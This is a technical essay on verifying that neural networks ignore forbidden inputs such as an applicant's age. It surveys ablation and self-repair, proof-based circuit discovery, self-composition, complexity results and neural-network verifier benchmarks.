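Language models contain backups of this kind. When GPT-2 small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads called name movers help put "Mary" in the output. Wang and colleagues traced this circuit and also found eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. The intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John", and removing all three name movers changes that lead by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their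 individual effects.

Their method, CoAx, finds backups by ablating each of the other heads twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. CoAx ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best score computed on the intact model. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

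Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be detected in the intact model. They construct a backup and an irrelevant component with the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based on those three quantities can distinguish them. CoAx can distinguish them, but only because an analyst has already specified which components to remove first. Without that knowledge, an analyst would have to try combinations, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs.

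This behaviour, called self-repair, is common. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches units off at random during training and might be expected to encourage redundancy. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, across several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Removing a helpful head sometimes even improved the prediction.

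Researchers disagree about the cause. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to normalisation, which scales up the remaining signals when an ablation shrinks the total. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put its share at no more than 4.5 per cent in the cases they audited. They argue that most "backups" oppose a signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on when it is removed. Removing the signal therefore also removes the opposition. To test this, they gradually varied the signal in four models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 components, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar gradual change in another model, where one kind of opposition faded almost to nothing as the researchers removed ten heads one by one.

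Under either explanation, the connections exist in the intact network, so a structural slice includes them. Ablation misses them because it measures only the net effect of one change. If an auditor removes a head that reads an applicant's age and the credit decision doesn't change, another head may still be passing age on. Changing the age in the input is a better experiment because the new value reaches every head at once.

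### Deletions that create an influence

Ablation also produces false alarms. Network A outputs a whatever the value of s. At a = 0.5 and s = 0.3, its four terms give 0.8 − 0 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. If the first term, ReLU(a + s), is replaced, the output depends on the replacement.

| Replacement for ReLU(a + s) | Output at s = 0.3 | Output for any s from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| zero | −0.3 | −s |
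| 1, its average if a and s are uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.7 | 1 − s |
| 1.3, its value when a = 0.5 and s = 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 − s |

Network A's output does not depend on s because its units cancel each other's effects. Replacing any one unit breaks the cancellation and makes the output depend on s. The measured changes are real, but they are properties of the altered network. If the experimenter instead replaces all four units with their values from the run at s = 0.8, the output is 0.5 again.

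### How much a clean set of tests proves

Random testing can give a precise statistical guarantee. To test non-interference, a tester draws an input and a second value for s at random, then checks whether swapping in the second value changes the output. If a fraction p of such pairs violates non-interference, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a thousand trials without a violation, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

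The trials must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use and must be new. A circuit search that tests 32,000 deletions on one set of prompts selects a circuit for doing well on those prompts, so they can't also serve as an independent check.

Even a valid bound from n clean trials cannot rule out triggers rarer than 3/n. Suppose a network uses s only when 20 yes-or-no inputs match one particular pattern. If all patterns are equally likely, about one input in a million matches, and 1,000 trials have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials, and it still would not hold if someone who knew the pattern chose inputs to match it.

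### Circuits with proofs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in February 2026, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan kept the greedy search but replaced the tests with proofs. Their algorithm removes a component only if a verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays faithful to the network over a continuous region made up of small boxes around a few reference inputs.

They define two guarantees. Write N for the network, C for the circuit and δ for a tolerance. A circuit is input-robust if, with the discarded components held at fixed values such as zero,

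|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

It is patching-robust if, for every reference input x,

|C(x, with the discarded components' values from z) − N(x)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

Verifiers normally analyse a single network, so to check input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. (A similar construction with two full copies of a network can test non-interference directly.) For patching-robustness, the circuit receives the fixed input x, while the full network receives any z from the region. Extra connections copy the discarded components' values from the full network into the circuit. A version with three branches checks both guarantees together.

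An input-robust circuit can certify a bound on how much a forbidden input s affects the network's output. If the circuit contains no path from s, its output cannot depend on s, because the discarded components hold constant values. The circuit therefore gives the same output for any two inputs in the region that differ only in s. The network's output is within δ of the circuit's on each input, so the network's two outputs differ by at most 2δ. The network itself thus satisfies approximate non-interference over the whole region.

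The circuits that Hadad and colleagues found do not exclude any inputs in this way, because they consist of neurons that read the whole image and filters that slide across it. The regions are also very small. On handwritten digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. A certificate for age would need a region that covers every age an applicant might have.

### Proved circuits compared with tested ones

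The experiments used four small image networks. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. For each circuit, the baseline search tested faithfulness on a batch of three reference images, while the proof-based search covered the boxes around the same images. Hadad and colleagues then used a verifier to check whether the circuits from the baseline search stayed faithful throughout those boxes.

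| Images | Components in network | Kept by testing | Kept by proof | Tested circuits that held throughout | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway views) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

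All the proved circuits held, as their proofs guarantee. Finding a tested circuit took less than a third of a second on average. Finding a proved one took longer, and it had between one and three more components, but its guarantee was much stronger. Testing on three images per circuit is a weak baseline, though. Sampling thousands of points from each box would probably have done better, but it still would not have produced a proof.

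The second experiment compared three ways of treating the discarded components. One search set them to zero, another set them to their average values, and the third proved that the circuit tolerated every value they could take on across the region.

| Images | Held after zero replacement | Held after average replacement | Sizes: zero, average, proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
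| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 176 s |

These percentages exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31 per cent of all checks for CIFAR-10 in the second experiment and between 1 and 12 per cent elsewhere.

The tolerances were generous. In the first experiment, the circuit's score for the correct answer could differ from the network's by up to 2 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on GTSRB, and its scores for the other answers could differ by any amount. In a separate MNIST test, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to keep half of the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. Tested circuits met this requirement 73 per cent of the time. They averaged 5.2 components, compared with 12.0 for the proved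 circuits.

Larger regions also leave fewer neurons to remove. When each MNIST pixel could move by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the tested circuits held, and the proved circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

### What patching-robustness guarantees

Patching robustness guarantees approximate non-interference from the components a circuit discards, at a finite list of reference inputs. When the circuit processes one of these inputs, the discarded components can take the values they have on any input in the region, and the output stays within δ of the network's original output. For the same reference input, any two such settings of the discarded components therefore give outputs at most 2δ apart.

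The proof does not cover other inputs to the circuit, even ones close to a reference input, or values that the discarded components take only outside the region. In Network B, if s is at most 0.9 throughout the region, h is always zero, so a circuit without it passes with a tolerance of zero. If the region extends to s = 1, h can reach 0.1, which moves the output by 1.

Patching-robustness also does not show that the output ignores a forbidden input s. If the circuit contains every component that reads s, then s can control the output entirely through the circuit. The proof would not rule this out because it holds the circuit's own input fixed.

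### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A circuit that keeps unnecessary components may keep a forbidden input with them, so it matters how thoroughly a search has removed them. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards with a small network built from XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has two yes-or-no inputs and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
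- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six. The two equal pairs cancel and v₆ is zero, so the output is x₂. Removing a component means setting it to zero. A circuit is faithful here only if it always outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks it | all six |
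| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with the circuit v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any of the five breaks it. The full network better shows the difference between quasi-minimality and local minimality, because v₆ can be removed without breaking it.

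Suppose x₁ is a forbidden input. The network's output does not depend on it, but both components of the subset-minimal circuit read it. Only the smallest circuit, v₁, does not. Even the smallest circuit can raise a false alarm. In Network A, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the smallest circuit consists of ReLU(a + s) and ReLU(s), which both read s. Searching by deletion cannot remove this false alarm, but folding the linear units together, as Lahav and Katz do, would.

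Stronger standards also take more work. For a network of 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven verifier queries, while one greedy pass takes 72. Repeating the pass until nothing changes gives a locally minimal circuit, but can take 2,628 queries.

### When greedy deletion is enough

Greedy deletion can get stuck at the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, where removing any single component makes the circuit unfaithful even though removing v₂ and v₃ together would keep it faithful. This happens because faithfulness is not monotonic, so adding a component can destroy it, as when v₂ is added to the faithful circuit {v₁}. Unions of dynamic slices have a similar defect.

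If faithfulness is monotonic, one greedy pass always finds a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one. When the search tried to remove any component outside the smaller circuit, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the circuit would have stayed faithful without that component, so the search would have removed it.

Hadad and colleagues give a condition that ensures monotonicity. The circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, and the region for patching must include the region for inputs. The possible activations must also be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if some components take their values from one run and the rest from another, some third run must produce exactly that combination. The proof for the smaller circuit then already covers every combination that can arise when a component is returned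 to it.

Closure is hard to satisfy in a feed-forward network because the first hidden layer determines the second. Combining the first layer's values from one run with the second layer's values from another usually gives a state that no input can produce. Taken literally, closure therefore fails for any network with two hidden layers unless the second layer's values are constant over the region. The guarantee of subset-minimality depends on closure, but the proofs of faithfulness do not.

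### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Suppose a network needs component r and at least one of two backups, p and q. Its minimal blocking sets are {r} and {p, q}, and the smallest selections that include a component from each are {r, p} and {r, q}. Such a selection is called a minimum hitting set. Hadad and colleagues prove that when faithfulness is monotonic, a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets is always a cardinally minimal circuit.

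Blocking sets also describe self-repair. Ablating components one at a time finds only the blocking sets with one member, so finding p and q requires removing them together. The algorithm tries all single components, then all pairs, then all triples, and computes a minimum hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. Under monotonicity, the size of this hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the hitting set is itself faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists.

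On 50 MNIST images, the team searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. No greedy circuit was smaller than the lower bound, and some matched it. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 487,344 triples. Testing all of them might still not reveal the name movers' backups, because the two groups together have eleven heads.

### Sufficient reasons

The same deletion search works on inputs instead of components, where it looks for a small sufficient set, one whose current values alone guarantee the prediction. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, survey methods for finding such sets, also known as abductive explanations. Their example has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

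h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃).

The score for class 1 is h₁ − 4h₂, and the score for class 2 is its negative. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3, the scores are 5 and −5, so the network chooses class 1. Fixing x₁ and x₃ at these values guarantees that choice, because the second hidden unit becomes ReLU(x₂ − 4), which is zero for every allowed x₂. Fixing only one of them does not guarantee it. For example, the network chooses class 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4 and x₃ = 0.

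If x₂ is the forbidden input, this proves that it cannot change the decision for this applicant. In general, a forbidden input has no effect on the decision at a given point exactly when the permitted inputs form a sufficient set there. One solver query per applicant can determine whether they do.

Sufficiency is always monotonic, unlike the faithfulness of circuits, because fixing another input only reduces the number of cases to cover. Greedy deletion therefore gives a subset-minimal explanation without any extra condition, but the order of deletion can affect which one. Suppose a decision is positive when a + s ≥ 1, where s is a forbidden input, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and both are currently 1. Fixing either input at 1 is enough to guarantee the decision. A search that releases a first has to keep s, so the explanation includes the forbidden input even though s cannot change the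 decision while a = 1. Trying to release forbidden inputs first avoids this false alarm.

Some methods extend the guarantee beyond a single applicant. One replaces fixed values with ranges. In the example above, class 1 is certain whenever x₁ is at least 1 and x₃ is at least 3. Craig interpolation, a more general method, takes the solver's proof that no other class is possible and extracts a weaker condition that still guarantees this. For this network, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 is enough, since h₂ is then always zero. The condition doesn't include x₂, so x₂ cannot change the decision anywhere in that part of the domain. It can matter elsewhere, for example when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.

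### Other certified circuits in 2026

"Certified" can also describe the search for a circuit rather than the network's behaviour. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) observed in *Certified Circuits* that adding or removing a few example inputs can change the circuit a search returns. Their method repeatedly deletes a random share of the examples, runs any existing search on the rest, and keeps only the components on which the runs agree. If each run drops each example with probability 0.9 and the method requires more than 95 per cent agreement, it guarantees, with a stated statistical confidence, that up to five changes to the examples will not alter the decision about a component.

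The resulting circuits were up to 80 per cent smaller and often worked better on unfamiliar images. But a stable circuit can still miss an influence. If no example for Network B has s above 0.9, every run will discard h, and the method will certify its removal.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves properties of circuits in language models. One such property is invariance, a form of non-interference for decisions, which requires the same decision for any two inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani verified circuits for choosing closing quotation marks and brackets, each over 128 inputs.

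A model the size of GPT-2 small had to be extensively rebuilt first. Somani removed the normalisation steps, replaced attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position, and retrained only the parts that read the programs' results. Retraining had to be limited to those parts because, in earlier small-scale trials, ordinary retraining had restored the model's performance by bypassing the installed program. The final quotation circuit has three edges. In 67 seconds, a solver verified its invariance and three other properties on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The exact circuit Somani extracted for brackets still contained all 144 heads.

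Somani states that the proofs apply only to the rebuilt model and the listed prompts, not to the original model or other text. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) also describes circuit proofs like those of Hadad and colleagues as limited to small models, because current verifiers struggle with modern transformers.

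## Checking non-interference exactly by comparing two copies of a network

Verifiers can check a circuit by joining it to the full network and comparing the two outputs. Joining a network to a second copy of itself gives a direct test of non-interference. Both copies receive the same permitted inputs p, but one receives forbidden inputs s and the other receives s′. A solver then searches the input domain for values at which

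N(p, s) ≠ N(p, s′).

If the solver finds such values, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network twice. If it proves that there are none, the network satisfies non-interference. So a correct solver that finishes misses no influence and raises no false alarms.

### Self-composition

The idea comes from program security. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) uses it to check that programs do not leak secrets. The method joins a program to a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name. Whenever the two halves start with equal public inputs, they must end with equal public outputs. This reduces a property of pairs of runs to a property of single runs of a longer program, which ordinary verification tools can check. The 2011 journal version of the paper argues that with the usual alternative, a type system that tracks secrecy levels,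 researchers have to redesign the system and prove it sound again for every new policy and language.

Comparing runs can remove the false alarms that dependence analysis raises. *Sound Symbolic Execution via Abstract Interpretation and its Application to Security* (Tiraboschi, Rezk and Rival, 2023) gives a program that causes the same false alarm as the six-line program, because it branches on a secret but sets y to 5 in both branches. Two runs can take four combinations of branches, and a solver can prove that y has the same value in both runs for each combination.

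Another of their programs contains a loop that runs an unknown number of times. Comparing runs fails on this program because the tool can follow only a limited number of iterations, but dependence analysis succeeds because the secret does not affect the loop. Tiraboschi and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. Feed-forward networks have no loops, so the comparison alone is enough for them.

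### Networks A and B, case by case

Once we fix which ReLUs are on in both copies, the difference between the outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Linear programming, a fast method for optimising such sums under linear constraints, can find the largest difference for that on/off pattern. A solver that checks every possible pattern therefore covers the whole domain.

In Network A, the signs of a + s and s determine the pattern. The output is the same in all four cases:

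| | s ≥ 0 | s < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a + s ≥ 0 | (a + s) − s = a | (a + s) + (−s) = a |
| a + s < 0 | −(−a − s) − s = a | −(−a − s) + (−s) = a |

Two copies give 16 combinations. Two of these are impossible because they require a to be positive in one copy and negative in the other. In the other 14, the difference is a − a = 0, which proves that s does not affect Network A's output for any real inputs.

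For Network B, suppose s and s′ lie between 0 and 1.

| s | s′ | N_B(a, s) − N_B(a, s′) |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0.9 | at most 0.9 | 0 |
| above 0.9 | at most 0.9 | 10(s − 0.9) |
| at most 0.9 | above 0.9 | −10(s′ − 0.9) |
| above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 10(s − s′) |

The second row gives a counterexample at a = 0.2, s = 1 and s′ = 0.5, where the outputs are 1.2 and 0.2. Random tests can miss the region where s is above 0.9, but the solver has to check it as a separate case. If the domain stops at s = 0.9, only the first row remains, and the solver proves non-interference.

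The drawback is the number of cases. A network with k ReLUs that can switch has up to 2ᵏ patterns, and two copies have up to 2²ᵏ. With 20 such ReLUs, that is about a million patterns for one copy and a trillion for two, although most are usually impossible.

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, when checking whether two different networks agree. They push a set of inputs through the first network, splitting the set wherever a ReLU switches, and then push each piece through the second network, rather than merging the two into one larger network. If corresponding ReLUs in the two networks switch at almost the same inputs, the splits leave very thin pieces, on which rounding errors can make the solver return a wrong answer. They therefore confirm with exact fractions that a piece is empty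 before discarding it. The same difficulty would arise in a non-interference check wherever a unit has a very small weight on the forbidden input.

### Why some networks are hard

In September 2026, Wurm used the two-copy construction to classify the difficulty of the problem. Take an enlarged input (p, s, s′) and define

N₁(p, s, s′) = N(p, s) and N₂(p, s, s′) = N(p, s′).

N satisfies non-interference exactly when N₁ and N₂ compute the same function. Building them takes time proportional to the size of N, so any tool that decides whether two networks are equivalent can also decide non-interference.

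For ReLU networks, both problems are co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the on/off pattern of both copies at a violation and the output that differs. Linear programming can then confirm that a violation with this pattern exists. A co-NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

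Wurm proves the hardness by translating logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of m clauses, such as "u or v or not w", and is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is a standard co-NP-complete problem. The network has one input z for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

1. For each variable, the network computes
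 T = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) and F = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z).
 T is 1 when z = 1, F is 1 when z = 0, and both are 0 when z = ½.
2. For each clause, it adds up the three matching values, using T for "u" and F for "not u". It caps the sum at 1 by computing ReLU(sum) − ReLU(sum − 1).
3. It adds the clause values to get M. When every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of clauses that are true.
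4. It outputs g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)), which is positive only if M exceeds m − 1.

Inputs between 0 and 1 do not offer a way round this, as Wurm shows by rounding each input to 0 or 1, with ½ going to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its values were zero before rounding, so M never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded inputs satisfy.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, then for any choice of inputs at least one clause fails, so M is at most m − 1 and g is zero everywhere. If the formula is satisfiable, g is 1 at a satisfying choice and 0 when every input is ½. So g is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If every input is forbidden, non-interference means that the output is constant, so anyone who could decide non-interference could decide whether the formula is unsatisfiable.

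For example, the two clauses "u or u or u" and "not u or not u or not u" contradict each other. At z = 0.9, the first clause has value 1 and the second has value 0, so M = 1 and g = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. g is also 0 at every other z. If we delete the second clause, m is 1 and g equals M, which rises from 0 at z = ½ to 1 at z = 1.

The worst case is no easier with only one or two forbidden inputs, which is what an auditor will usually have. Suppose the only forbidden input is t, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the network outputs ReLU(g − t). If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is always zero. Otherwise, some setting of the permitted inputs makes g equal to 1, and raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Wurm uses this network to show that monotonicity, the requirement that an output never fall as a given input rises, is co-NP-hard to check. Because the output depends on t exactly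 when the formula is satisfiable, non-interference is also co-NP-hard to check, even with a single forbidden input.

Counterfactual fairness, in Wurm's version, is co-NP-complete too. It requires the network to make the same decision when a fixed rule flips a protected attribute. This is the same as non-interference for decisions if the attribute is coded as 0 or 1, but it can be weaker if the attribute has many values. For example, if age is scaled from 0 to 1 and the rule replaces it with one minus its value, the check compares 0.2 with 0.8 but never with 0.5. A network that approved only loan applicants aged between 0.4 and 0.6 would pass, even though its decisions depend on age.

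### What this means for trained networks

Co-NP-completeness implies that, unless P = NP, no complete verifier is fast on every network, but any particular trained network may still be easy to check. The networks in the proof have carefully chosen weights, so one might hope that a little randomness, like that from training, would eliminate the hard cases.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that random noise alone does not guarantee fast exact verification. An adversary chooses a network, then random noise changes every weight and bias. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed a threshold. Even when the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), no exact verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every starting network, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The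 result holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose units each have at most three inputs.

The proof starts with formulas of m clauses that are either satisfiable or so far from satisfiable that every assignment of truth values violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The network's highest output is above the threshold by m/60 if the formula is satisfiable, and below it by at least m/60 otherwise. The total effect of the noise grows with m, but more slowly than this margin, so the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses, the smallest number in the construction, this bound is about 0.03 per cent.

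This hardness also applies to non-interference if a final ReLU, exempt from the noise, outputs the amount by which the network exceeds the threshold. The output is constant if the network never exceeds the threshold and varies otherwise.

Soltanalian's theorem allows fast verification when a network has few inputs, few ReLUs that can switch, a special architecture, or wide margins produced by training, and the paper does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. These conditions are a better guide to how hard a particular network is to verify than its worst-case complexity class.

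A little noise can also make a network fail the exact test. If we change the first output weight of Network A from 1 to 1.001, its output becomes 1.001a + 0.001s for a and s between 0 and 1. The solver will correctly report a violation, although s can change the output by at most 0.001. Rounding can cause a violation even with the original weights. In standard double-precision arithmetic with a = 0.1, Network A returns 0.1 when s = 0 but 0.10000000000000003 when s = 0.2.

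### A tolerance without a harder problem

Trained networks tend to fail the exact condition by negligible margins. Wurm's alternative, output indistinguishability, compares the outputs that a network N can produce for two populations, A₁ and A₂. For every input x in A₁, some input x′ in A₂ must produce an output within δ of N(x), and the same must hold with the populations swapped.

This condition has the form "for every x there exists an x′", so a single pair of inputs can no longer refute it. Refuting it requires an x for which every x′ fails. Wurm shows that the problem is in the class Π₂ᴾ, one level above co-NP, and conjectures that it is complete for that class. If so, ordinary equivalence checkers probably can't handle it.

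Output indistinguishability also answers a different question. Consider

N(p, s) = ReLU(p − s) + ReLU(s − p) = |p − s|,

where p ranges from 0 to 1. The first population has s = 0 and the second has s = 1. Both can produce every output from 0 to 1, so the network passes with δ = 0. Yet for someone with p = 0, changing s from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1. The condition compares sets of outputs, so it can't detect that individuals have swapped places within them. It also ignores how often each output occurs, so an observer might still be able to guess someone's population from the output.

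A network that ignores s can also fail. For example, N(p, s) = p fails for any δ below ½ if p runs from 0 to ½ in one population and from ½ to 1 in the other, because the two sets of outputs differ. This failure may matter to someone studying disparities between groups, but it is not evidence that the network uses s.

Approximate non-interference keeps the comparison between matched individuals and lets their outputs differ by at most ε. Wurm does not classify this condition, but its complexity follows from Wurm's membership lemma. The lemma describes a network in a logical language that allows addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, and comparisons. For example, y = ReLU(z) means

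(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

Joining one such statement for each unit gives a description of the whole network that grows only in proportion to the network's size. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the complexity of checking a property written in this language depends on how often the property alternates between "for all" and "there exists". Checking a property that uses only "for all" is in co-NP.

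We can apply this to two copies that share p. The tolerance adds two linear conditions for each output, N(p, s) − N(p, s′) ≤ ε and N(p, s′) − N(p, s) ≤ ε. All the variables still fall under a single "for all", so approximate non-interference is in co-NP. It is also co-NP-hard for any fixed tolerance below 1, because Wurm's g is either zero everywhere or takes both values 0 and 1. It is therefore co-NP-complete, like the exact version.

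Teuber and colleagues proved a matching result for two networks whose outputs must stay within ε of each other. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) reports a problem in the membership half of the earlier proof for this kind of equivalence, but the derivation from Wurm's lemma does not rely on that half. The same 2024 paper proves that finding an input on which two networks give different answers is NP-complete. The two-copy construction turns checking that a forbidden input never changes the decision into this kind of comparison, so that check is also in co-NP.

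Wurm lists as an open problem whether any condition between exact non-interference and output indistinguishability is both meaningful for trained networks and checkable in co-NP. Approximate non-interference seems to be such a condition. It follows from exact non-interference, and it implies output indistinguishability with δ = ε when both populations have the same range of permitted inputs.

The tolerance hardly changes the solver's task. Swapping s and s′ reverses the sign of the difference, so the solver only needs to search for one kind of violation per output, N(p, s) − N(p, s′) > ε. For Network B with s between 0 and 1, the solver finds a violation at a tolerance of 0.99 but none at 1. Other methods compute a numerical bound on the difference directly.

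### The networks that verifiers can handle

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a complete verifier as one that never returns "unknown". Incomplete verifiers sometimes do, but they can handle larger networks because they approximate. Leading complete tools combine the two approaches. They first compute bounds on each ReLU's input, which determine whether many of the ReLUs are on or off. They then enclose the remaining ReLUs between straight lines. If the resulting bounds on the output are too loose to decide whether the property holds, the tool splits a ReLU or an input range into two cases and tries again.

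Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which tries an attack and then computes bounds without splitting cases, solved 46 per cent.

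A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of whether a non-interference check will succeed, because the size of the input domain matters at least as much.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Domain of each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole range of states |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | a range of flight situations |
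| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | changes of up to 1/255 per pixel around one image |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small changes around one image |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image |

A certificate that a credit model ignores age has to cover the whole input domain, so the task is closer to those in the first two rows than to those in the last three. Exact checks therefore look realistic for small models with a few inputs. The VGG16 result gives little reason to expect them to be feasible for a large image model over all images. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation to make them easier to verify.

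Even networks trained to be verifiable can take a long time to verify. One benchmark's organiser ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems across six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 5 per cent of them, and on 14 per cent for the worst network. Rewriting a network can also make the same property harder to prove, even if the network still computes the same function. Another benchmark does this by rewriting networks to have more ReLUs that can switch.

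None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests for non-interference, but the competition has become better suited to it. The old standard format for properties could not express two uses of the same network, so an auditor had to build the combined network by hand. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, removes this limit. The competition's extended track included 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu that exist only in the new format. Monotonicity also compares two runs, so progress on these problems should carry over fairly directly to non-interference.

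Bugs in a verifier's code can make its answers wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN in one case, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. To catch such errors, one benchmark turns 100 logical formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much as Wurm's proof does. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program could check whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

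### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write very large proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Such proofs used to take experts years. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude turned existing tests into formal statements and proved that the programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

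This removes much of the human labour from software verification, but the main limit on verifying a network is computing time. Solvers already work automatically, and they run out of time because there are too many cases to check. AI authorship can't remove this obstacle in general. If every network that satisfied non-interference had a short proof of it, the problem would be in NP as well as co-NP, and so would every other problem in co-NP. Most complexity theorists doubt this. If they are right, some networks that satisfy non-interference have no short proof for a person or an AI to find.

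AI could still help where a short proof exists but a solver doesn't search for it. Suppose a network adds together 50 copies of Network A, each with its own a and s. A solver that only splits cases could have to check 4⁵⁰ cases, about 10³⁰, before counting those added by the second copy of the whole network. A mathematician could complete the proof by applying the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) a hundred times. However, trained weights rarely cancel so neatly, and it is unknown how often trained networks have other kinds of short proof.

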